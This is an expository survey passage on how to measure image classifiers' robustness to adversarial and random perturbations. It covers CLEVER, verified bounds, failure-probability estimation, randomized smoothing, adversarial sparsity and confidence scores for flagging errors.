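*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studied attacks that alter only a few input values. Vulnerability depended on how sensitivity was spread over the inputs, and total sensitivity alone did not determine it. The same holds for a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images whose margin has a gradient of Euclidean length 1. If all the sensitivity is in one value, changing that value by 0.5 can lower the margin by 0.5. If the sensitivity is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, changing one value by 0.5 can lower the margin by 0.009. Under a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, the order reverses, and the margin can fall by 0.03 in the first case and 1.74 in the second. A sensitivity norm that doesn't match the perturbation budget can therefore rank two networks in the wrong order.

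Neither test used classifiers, and neither shows that a Jacobian norm can substitute for running an attack. Even in theory, the link holds only for small perturbations. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) bounds the squared change in a network's output by ε² times the squared Jacobian norm, plus a remainder that is negligible only when the perturbation budget ε is small enough.

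### CLEVER

CLEVER estimates the steepest slope near an input, without any proven guarantee. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed the score, presented in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, to work on large networks and not depend on any particular attack. It is computed for one image and one rival class at a time.

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around the image.
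2. At each point, compute the gradient of the gap between the two logits and take its dual norm. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the fitted end point serves as the estimate of the steepest slope.
5. Divide the gap at the original image by that estimate. If the result exceeds R, report R.

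A score against every rival requires a separate run for each, and the smallest result counts.

The fitting step is needed because even 512,000 random points will probably miss the steepest one. Under extreme value theory, the suitably rescaled maxima of large random samples can converge to only three families of distributions, if they converge at all. Weng and colleagues chose the family with a finite upper end because the slopes have an upper limit. For nearly all images, a statistical test found no significant departure from that distribution. This supports the choice of curve, but the estimate depends on the curve's extreme upper end, where there are few data or none.

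The table compares average scores with the average distances found by attacks, for a randomly chosen wrong class. The Euclidean distances come from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the maximum-norm distances from a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method.

| Network | Attack, Euclidean | CLEVER, Euclidean | Attack, maximum norm | CLEVER, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.01 | 1.23 | 0.264 | 0.088 |
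| The same, distilled | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.238 | 0.091 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| The same, distilled | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

On average the score is below the attack distance, as a lower bound should be. Defensive distillation, which had seemed to make networks almost immune, raises both the Euclidean score and the attack distance only moderately. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation makes networks more resilient. Their maximum-norm results for digits are evidence against this, since the attack distance fell while the score rose slightly.

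The averages hide cases in which the Euclidean score exceeded the distance to an actual error, which a true lower bound can never do. This happened for 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, depending on how the wrong class was chosen, and for at most 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, a smaller network. Weng and colleagues report that the excess was fairly small. These percentages are minimums, because a better attack might have found closer errors on other images.

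The choice of R may be part of the trouble. Weng and colleagues set it to 5 throughout and draw the points uniformly. In a Euclidean ball of radius 5 in 3,072 dimensions, 99.8% of the volume lies more than 4.99 from the centre. The attack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network moved images an average of only 0.37. Nearly all the sampled slopes therefore come from images far more distorted than the adversarial examples, and they may be steeper or gentler than the slopes closer to the original image.

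### The staircase objection

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) constructed a case in which CLEVER fails completely. He rounded every pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to a fragile network. The images look the same, and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random point is almost certainly zero. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of zero and gives the network the best possible score.

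CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep, very narrow ramp, which satisfies the theory's conditions. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each pixel's range, the chance that any of the 512,000 points has even one of its 3,072 values on a ramp is about 0.16%. The estimate is therefore almost certainly still zero, even though the true steepest slope is enormous.

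He adds that every function on a computer is a step function, because numbers have finitely many digits. The steps are usually too small to matter, but saturated units inside a network can cause the same failure, and a user could not detect it from CLEVER's output. He also points out that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its result may not be a valid bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for a network's own designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. Their workaround is to round the image as usual but ignore the rounding when computing gradients, on the grounds that a rounded image is close to the original. On a 121-layer ImageNet network, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without any defence, 0.102 with each colour cut to eight levels, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither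 defence raised the score, so the workaround removed the false robustness.

Weng and colleagues conclude that Goodfellow's concerns "can be safely eliminated", but this claims too much because their workaround requires someone to notice the masking step and have a smooth substitute for it. They also point out that CLEVER avoids saturated outputs by using logits, but this does not help with saturated units in earlier layers, and they make the score conditional on working gradients. Replacing one rounding step also does not answer the more general objection, which the Inception-v3 results support without any masking.

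The reply also introduced a second-order score. It uses the slope b at the input itself and estimates only the greatest curvature a in the ball, which gives a distance of

(−b + √(b² + 2a · g(x))) / a.

For the function 1 − 0.1t − t², where b is 0.1 and a is 2, this gives the correct value of 0.95. The improvement was uneven on a small CIFAR-10 network, where the second-order score was the larger of the two on 82% of images when the rival class was the runner-up, but on only 24% when it was chosen at random. Both scores averaged well below the attack distances, and both still depend on sampling.

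### Verified lower bounds

Turning the estimate into a guarantee requires a proven upper bound on the slope throughout the region. The oldest method computes this bound by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. It is quick, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as possible, which rarely happens. For a three-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, trained on handwritten digits, this method guarantees an average maximum-norm distance of 0.00007, while the nearest errors that attacks found were 0.148 away.

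*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tighter method, Fast-Lin, for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For a given budget, Fast-Lin first works out the range of values that can reach each unit. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit behaves linearly and needs no approximation. If the range includes both signs, Fast-Lin bounds the unit's output between two parallel lines. For a range from −1 to 3, for example, the output for an incoming value y always lies between 0.75y and 0.75y + 0.75. Fast-Lin combines these bounds layer by layer to enclose each logit between two linear functions of the image. The worst case for a linear function follows exactly from the dual norm, as before. Fast-Lin then searches for the largest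 budget at which the predicted class provably keeps the highest logit.

The next table gives maximum-norm distances to a randomly chosen wrong class, averaged over 100 digits. The exact distances come from Reluplex, a program that splits the problem into cases according to which units are active.

| Layers × units | Fast-Lin (proved) | CLEVER (estimated) | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
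| 3 × 20 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.071 | not feasible | 0.129 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.022 | 0.072 | not feasible | 0.148 |

On the two small networks, the attack overestimated the exact distance to the nearest error by 4% and 19%, while the proved lower bound was too small by a factor of 2.5 to 3. On average, the CLEVER estimate fell between the proved and exact distances. For the large networks, the exact distance is unknown. The attack's distance is 4 to 7 times the proved bound, and either the attack's overestimate or the bound's underestimate could account for most of that gap.

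Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image on the network with 2 × 1,024 units and 1.1 seconds on the deeper one. A method based on linear programming took 21 and 53 seconds and gave bounds about 10% better. Reluplex can need hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden units. Better programming cannot fully solve this problem, because computing the exact distance is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Weng and colleagues prove that even approximation is hard when the budget limits the sum of all changes. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the true distance for a network with n units (roughly nine for 10,000 units). Particular networks may be far easier.

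Developers of verification tools must still choose between approximate bounds and complete verification, which requires more computation, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Because speed matters, researchers compare the tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and that the organisers ran every tool on hardware of equal cost.

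A 2026 experiment shows what extra computation can buy. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) combines margins with bounds on the slope, and tests a series of increasingly careful bounds on a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.1:

| Time per image | Share certified |
|---|---|
| 22 ms | 76.4% |
| 108 ms | 91.6% |
| 293 ms | 93.7% |
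| 383 ms | 93.7% |
| 563 ms | 95.4% |

Increasing the computation fivefold certified another 15% of the images, and a further fivefold increase added less than 4%. The remaining images may still be robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a loose bound can reject a robust input, just as a weak attack can pass one that isn't robust. Certificates obtained by adding random noise can also be conservative. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which tests networks that predict a number instead of a class, the distances found by attack averaged 3.4 times the certified ones.

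## How much of the neighbourhood fails

The distance to the nearest error does not show how common errors are. Two images can each have their nearest error at a distance of 0.2, even if almost no other small change alters the prediction for the first image and half of such changes alter it for the second. An attacker can exploit both images, but only the second will often be misclassified under random camera noise.

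Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure this with the probability of failure,

q = P(m(x + δ) ≤ 0),

where m is the logit margin and δ is a random perturbation. The tester has to state the distribution of δ. It might be uniform noise within a maximum-norm budget or Gaussian noise on every pixel, and the same network and image will have a different failure probability under each. Many later papers report 1 − q instead and call it probabilistic robustness.

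### A frequency and an output

The correct-class probability p_y comes from running the network once on one image. The failure probability is the network's error rate over many altered images, so a p_y of 0.73 does not mean that the network misclassifies 27% of them.

The two numbers can be far apart for a two-class linear classifier. If every input value has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the change in the margin m is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖∇m‖, where ‖∇m‖ is the Euclidean length of the margin's gradient. The failure probability is therefore Φ(−m / (σ‖∇m‖)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

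| Classifier | Margin | Gradient length | p_y | Failure probability at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10 | 0.73 | 16% |
| Original, logits multiplied by 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.99995 | 16% |
| Gentler slope | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.00003% |

Rescaling the logits changes p_y but not the failure probability. Two classifiers with the same p_y can have failure probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 500,000.

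### What random draws can rule out

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to draw n independent random perturbations and count the errors. If the true probability is q, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n draws without an error is therefore about 3/n. For a thousand such draws the bound is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion error-free draws for each image.

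Estimating a small failure probability takes more samples than bounding it. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, which means about 100 million samples if one perturbation in a million fails.

### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues reduce this computation with multi-level splitting, a method that physicists devised around 1950 to estimate how often particles pass through a barrier. It replaces one rare event with a sequence of fairly common ones. The logit margin is used to define these events because it measures how close each harmless perturbation came to causing an error.

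1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from the stated distribution and compute the margin for each.
2. Set a level that only the tenth with the smallest margins reach. If more than a tenth already have a margin of zero or less, set the level at zero.
3. Record the share that reached the level, discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps. Reject any step that raises the margin above the level, and accept the others at rates that preserve the stated distribution.
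5. Repeat from the second step until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

If a tenth of the perturbations reach each of the first five levels and 40% reach the last, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million. When errors are ten times rarer, splitting needs one more round, while plain sampling needs ten times as many draws.

With more than two classes, p_y could not set the levels, because of its uncertain band between 1/K and 1/2.

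If the neighbourhood contained no errors, the procedure would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero when the product falls below a chosen threshold. As with an attack, a positive result proves that an error exists, but a zero does not rule one out.

One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that violations existed for 172 of 500 properties and not for the other 328. Splitting got all 500 right. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. On a network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and plain sampling took about an hour. The two methods agreed where errors were common enough for plain sampling to work. Estimates of much rarer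 errors on large networks can't be checked against plain sampling, and the main evidence for them is that they stabilise as the number of random steps grows.

Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier while a proof-based method trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures at a budget of 0.2 became rarer, but failures at 0.3 began to increase again after about 20 passes through the training data, and a certificate at 0.1 would not have shown either trend.

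### Rare failures with an error close by

The nearest error can be close to an input even when the failure probability is tiny. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ crosses it with probability Φ(−d/σ). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) inverts this formula to calculate the distance from the failure rate. When 1% of draws fail at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, at a distance of about 0.23.

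An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. This is nearly 170 times the distance to the boundary, yet 99% of the draws cause no error. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part has a typical size of 0.1, while the rest moves the image parallel to the boundary.

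Cutting the failure rate from 1% to one in a billion moves the boundary only from a distance of 0.23 to 0.60. For most test images, the flat-boundary formula came close to the actual distances in neural networks, so adversarial examples are about as near as the networks' error rates in noise would suggest.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a related bound. If the nearest point of a flat boundary is at distance ε, and the tester draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius δ, the failure probability is at most

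½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball with five times the radius needed to reach the boundary, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

They also compared attacks with random noise on real networks. For each image that a gradient-based attack could get misclassified, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times the size of the smallest successful attack. The table gives the share of these images on which at least one draw caused an error. The first three rows are medians over two-class problems.

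| Test images | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion items | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

Random noise was a poor way to find these errors, but it found far more of them than the flat-boundary theory allows. At ten times the radius, the bound for CIFAR-10 is one failure in ten million draws, so 2,000 draws should expose errors for at most about 0.02% of the images. They exposed errors for 40%. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attack overestimated the distances. The overestimate would not have to be huge, because a flat boundary would produce a rate of about 40% if the nearest errors were at 0.63 times the measured distance.

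Sutton and colleagues trace the effect to the gap between the data and the boundary. A modest gap is enough to hide the weakness from random tests. In a model where typical inputs approach the boundary as the number of dimensions grows, the failure probability stays above a fixed value and random tests reveal the weakness.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also produce a guarantee, as in randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with the original network, and returns the most frequent class. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies assigned to that class, and p_B the share assigned to the runner-up.

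Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If the tester knows only p_A, the worst case is that one rival holds all the rest, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

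The worst case is again a flat boundary, because of all the regions that the noise hits with probability p_A, one with a flat edge loses probability fastest when the input moves. After a move of length r, the winning class therefore keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) of the votes, which is more than half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes, this radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

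As with p_y, a share below one half can still guarantee a radius if the tester knows the runner-up's share. With the same noise, a top share of 45% and a runner-up share of 10% give a radius of 0.14. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states a more general form of the guarantee that also covers other kinds of noise and discrete data.

The guarantee belongs only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still have an error at a distance of 0.01. Accuracy also falls, because the network has to classify very noisy pictures. Raising σ increases the radius for a given share of the votes, but it also makes the votes less unanimous. If doubling σ to 0.5 cuts the winning share from 99% to 80%, the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.42.

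The network's votes are a sample, so the tester has to replace p_A with a lower confidence bound. Even if all n votes agree, the rule of 3/n limits the radius that the tester can certify with 95% confidence:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 2.7σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 4.0σ |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999997 | 5.0σ |

Ten thousand times as much computation does not even double the radius.

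Sutton and colleagues argue that certification with noise is inefficient in high dimensions, because a tester would need exponentially many samples to see a single error. This holds if the length of the noise vector stays fixed as the number of dimensions n grows. In randomized smoothing, the noise in each coordinate has a fixed standard deviation σ, so the vector's length grows with √n. Their bound then approaches ½exp(−ε²/(2σ²)), which doesn't depend on n. Their stronger objection is that training CIFAR-10 networks with large random noise greatly reduced accuracy, while attacks still succeeded nearly as often as before.

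### Adversarial sparsity

An image with one adversarial example lowers robust accuracy as much as an image with billions of them. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Robust accuracy would still be zero, the same as with no defence. Counting errors by random sampling would rarely help, for the reasons just given, so they restrict an attack to a subset of the allowed perturbations and measure how large the subset must be for the attack to succeed.

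With a maximum-norm budget, the procedure for one image is:

1. Move every pixel value up or down by the full budget, choosing each direction at random.
2. Put the values in a random order and allow PGD to reset only the first k of them.
3. Search for the smallest k at which PGD finds an error.
4. Average this number over 100 random starts.

A higher adversarial sparsity means that errors are harder to find. Under a Euclidean budget, the attack must stay within a certain angle of a random direction, and sparsity is the average angle it needs to cause an error. Olivier and Raj compute sparsity only for images that the unrestricted attack can break.

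An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a sparsity of 56.8, meaning that the attack needed to control an average of only about 57 of the 3,072 input values, with random noise in all the others. Adversarially trained networks scored above 200. Three of them had the same robust accuracy of 57.5% but sparsities of 209, 227 and 230. On the images that still failed, the attack had to control about a tenth more values against the two networks with higher sparsity than against the third.

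The measure also distinguishes between networks whose robust accuracy is zero. Compressing images as JPEGs before classification, a defence that stronger attacks had broken, raised sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9. RICAP, a training method that patches several pictures together, raised it to 105. Unrestricted attacks succeeded on every image against both networks, so robust accuracy doesn't reflect either gain. Under a Euclidean budget, JPEG compression lowered sparsity slightly, from 0.180 to 0.161 radians, so any protection it gives depends on the norm.

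Comparing sparsity between networks with different robust accuracies can be misleading. A better defence may make the images with the fewest errors around them robust, leaving only the most fragile ones in the average. One adversarially trained network had 47.19% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 277, while a more robust one had 65.83% and 202.

Sparsity also depends on how the harmful combinations are arranged. If they were scattered at random, a sparsity of 57 would correspond to roughly one harmful combination in 2⁵⁷. But if a network fails whenever one particular pixel value goes up, half of all combinations are harmful. For half of the random starts, the attack then succeeds without changing any values. For the rest, it succeeds only once it can change that pixel value, which comes after about 1,536 others in the random order. The average sparsity is about 768, so a network that fails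 on half of all combinations would look far more robust than any that Olivier and Raj tested. Gradient masking can also inflate the score, because the search relies on PGD.

### Training for the average case

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 networks on seven data sets to find out which training methods lower the failure probability. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Kept" is the average chance that a prediction that was correct without noise stays correct under uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per value. The last two columns show "Kept" multiplied by clean accuracy, which is approximately the share of all images that the network classifies correctly under noise.

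| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Kept, 0.03 | Kept, 0.12 | Right overall, 0.03 | Right overall, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.00% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that looks for the altered image with the widest region of errors around it. It took 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for training on noise.

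The last two columns show that at 0.03, the network trained on noise is right about ten percentage points more often than the one trained with PGD, because it makes far fewer errors to begin with. Adversarial training does better only when the noise is much larger, and even at 0.12, a network trained on Gaussian noise reached 79.6% overall, level with PGD. So for small perturbations, the results don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", or their suggestion that there may be little practical need for methods designed for random noise.

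The benchmark reasonably leaves out misclassified images so that consistently wrong predictions don't raise a network's score. Counting these images as failures would also prevent that, without hiding the loss of clean accuracy. The reported differences between training and test images seem to use another convention. For PGD at 0.03, the difference is 11.4 points, which is impossible if the test score is 99.63% and no score can exceed 100%.

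Failure rates also vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. On the ordinary network, 89.82% of the images fail on at most 1% of the draws at 0.03. These images contribute at most 0.9 percentage points to the average failure rate of 2.36%, so the remaining tenth of the images account for more than three-fifths of the failures.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, a method from September 2026, gives up some resistance to attacks in return for fewer random failures. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, generate altered images with a mixture of gradient steps and random noise, then give less weight to those with a very high loss. Their comparison with PGD training again counts random failures only on images that the network first got right:

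| Network and data | Training | Clean | Under PGD attack | Kept, noise 0.1 | Kept, noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | New method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| WRN-50-2, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 92.06% | 58.99% |
| WRN-50-2, CIFAR-100 | New method | 49.95% | 17.26% | 92.28% | 67.12% |

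Clean accuracy is nearly equal within each pair, so this comparison is fairer than the one in PRBench. The gain is small at the lower noise level but is 3.6 and 8.1 points at the higher one. On CIFAR-10, the loss under attack is 13 points, more than a quarter of the robust accuracy, though Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir describe the loss as nominal.

They credit the weighting for part of the gain, but their explanation is hard to accept. Each image's weight is proportional to exp(−β × loss), and they suggest a β of 0.001, so two images whose losses differ by 10 would get weights that differ by only 1%. Yet removing the weights lowered the last figure in the table from 67.12% to 63.98%. On the smaller CIFAR-100 network, removing them made almost no difference at that noise level (59.78% with the weights, 59.83% without).

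### Who chooses the input

Supporters of the average-case view argue that most systems never face an ideal attacker. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, apply this argument to hospitals, where images degrade when a camera loses focus or equipment ages. They tested two networks on images of bowel tissue in nine classes. A ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 90.68% had a probabilistic robustness of 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. A larger ResNet-50 reached 72.32% and 40.74%. These failures are common enough to matter even without an attacker, and most of them would fall outside a small norm budget.

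A failure probability predicts how often a system will err in use only if the stated distribution resembles the inputs the system will receive. The corruption types were adapted from general computer vision, and a clinic's cameras may blur images less often or less severely, so the percentages are not forecasts for a hospital.

Even without an attacker, the acceptable failure probability depends on how often the system runs. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second and fails independently on one in a billion will make an error about once a year. A fleet of 10,000 such cameras will make an error about once an hour.

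The rarity of errors gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one error and does not draw inputs at random. Someone who can read the network's margins could use multi-level splitting to find an error with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in about 20 rounds. Gradients usually make the search much faster. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest error may matter more against an effective adversary, and that their method can miss errors that are too rare. Olivier and Raj want robust accuracy to remain the main measure for comparing strong defences.

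Huang (2026) argues in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* that how many inputs are vulnerable is a separate question from whether a given attacker can reach the errors. A weak attacker who can only submit random changes and see whether they work needs about 1/q attempts on average, where q is the failure probability. An attacker who can see scores or gradients is not limited by q in this way.

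Some systems face both random and adversarial perturbations. The ballot readers that Mahmood and colleagues studied must handle dust and stray pen marks, and the failure probability under realistic dirt is the right measure for those. The same study also considers a dishonest printing firm that chooses its pattern after studying the network. A failure probability of one in a billion offers no assurance against that firm if a faint pattern that causes an error exists and the firm can find it.

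## Flagging likely errors when the true label is unknown

Without true labels, operators need a confidence score to decide which predictions a person should check. The simplest score is the top-class probability, and few of the many proposed alternatives reliably beat it.

### Four scores from one output

Four common scores use only the softmax probabilities:

- The top-class probability is the largest p_k.
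- The top-two gap is the largest p_k minus the second largest.
- The entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equal.
- The Gini score is 1 − Σ p_k². Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, explain it as the chance that two classes drawn at random from the softmax probabilities differ.

A low top-class probability or top-two gap signals doubt, and so does a high entropy or Gini score. With three or more classes, the scores can disagree about which of two outputs is more doubtful:

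| | Output A | Output B | More doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | |
| Top-class probability | 0.50 | 0.52 | A |
| Top-two gap | 0.01 | 0.28 | A |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 1.03 | B |
| Gini score | 0.51 | 0.61 | B |

Output A is almost a tie between two classes. Output B has one class that is clearly the most likely but spreads the rest of its probability more widely, which raises its entropy and Gini score.

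With two classes, all four scores rank inputs identically. If the larger probability is p, the top-two gap is 2p − 1, the Gini score is 2p(1 − p), and the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the gap grows and the other two shrink, so each score sorts inputs by p. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) tested the four scores on film reviews labelled positive or negative and got identical results.

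None of these scores depends on which class is correct. If a network gives "cat" 0.65 and "dog" 0.35, every score is the same whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. In contrast, p_y is 0.65 if the picture shows a cat and 0.35 if it shows a dog.

### Measuring how well a score finds errors

Suppose a network makes five predictions with top-class probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, and the ones at 0.95 and 0.55 are wrong. Researchers could use several measures to rate how well these probabilities flag the two errors.

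- **Area under the ROC curve (AUROC).** This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. Four of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Area under the risk-coverage curve.** Coverage is the share of predictions that the operators accept, and risk is the error rate among those. Accepting the one, two, three, four or five most confident predictions gives risks of 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.30. Lower is better, but even a perfect ordering would score 0.13 here. Many papers subtract this minimum and report the excess, 0.17.
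- **Average percentage of faults detected (APFD).** A tester checks the least confident predictions first and wants to find errors early. With n inputs and k errors at positions o_1 to o_k, the value is 1 − Σo_i/(kn) + 1/(2n). The errors here are at positions 1 and 4, which gives 0.6.
- **Area under the precision-recall curve.** Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of errors flagged. Averaging the precision at each error gives (1 + 1/2)/2, or 0.75.

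APFD, which software testers use, is closely related to AUROC, which machine-learning researchers use. The best possible APFD in the example is 0.8 and the worst is 0.2. Feng and colleagues rescale APFD so that these become 1 and 0, which turns 0.6 into 0.67, the same as the AUROC. If there are no ties, the rescaled APFD always equals the AUROC, because both count the pairs in which an error and a correct prediction are in the wrong order.

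For a random ordering, the area under the precision-recall curve roughly equals the network's error rate, so the area tends to be larger for a less accurate network. It is a fair way to compare two scores on the same classifier, but not to compare different classifiers.

Many errors can go undetected even when AUROC is high. Corbière and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network whose top-class probability had an AUROC of 91.5%, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 47.5% of the errors. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this rate was 30% to 43% for three other CIFAR-10 networks.

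### ConfidNet

When a prediction is wrong, the top-class probability can be close to 1, but p_y cannot exceed 1/2. This is why Corbière and colleagues wanted to estimate p_y for new inputs. They trained a second network, ConfidNet, to predict it without the label:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way, then freeze its weights.
2. Compute p_y for every training image, using the known label.
3. Pass the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer through five new layers that end in a single number ĉ between 0 and 1.
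4. Train only the new layers to minimise the average of (ĉ − p_y)².
5. Copy the classifier's feature layers and fine-tune the copy for ConfidNet. The original classifier stays unchanged, and so do its predictions.

The table compares ConfidNet with the top-class probability. The precision-recall columns treat errors as the cases to find.

| Data and network | Precision-recall, top-class | Precision-recall, ConfidNet | AUROC, top-class | AUROC, ConfidNet |
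|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 37.70% | 57.37% | 97.13% | 97.83% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 35.05% | 45.89% | 98.63% | 98.82% |
| House numbers | 48.18% | 50.72% | 93.20% | 93.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36% | 49.94% | 91.53% | 92.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.99% | 73.68% | 85.67% | 86.28% |
| Road scenes, every pixel | 48.53% | 50.51% | 84.42% | 85.02% |

ConfidNet was better in every row, but its AUROC gain was never more than 0.7 points. The large precision-recall gains occurred only on handwritten digits. Networks for that task are more than 97% accurate, so these gains were probably measured on fewer than 300 errors among 10,000 test images. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures the uncertainty of the combined result. ConfidNet's lead over this method was even smaller on CIFAR-10, at 92.12%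 against 92.08%.

### Too few errors to learn from

ConfidNet learns from the classifier's own training images, and a well-fitted classifier gives nearly all of them a p_y close to 1. If 1% of the training images are errors with a p_y of 0.1 and the rest have a p_y of 0.99, a second network that always outputs the average p_y would have a squared loss of only 0.008, so training does little to teach the network to recognise the errors.

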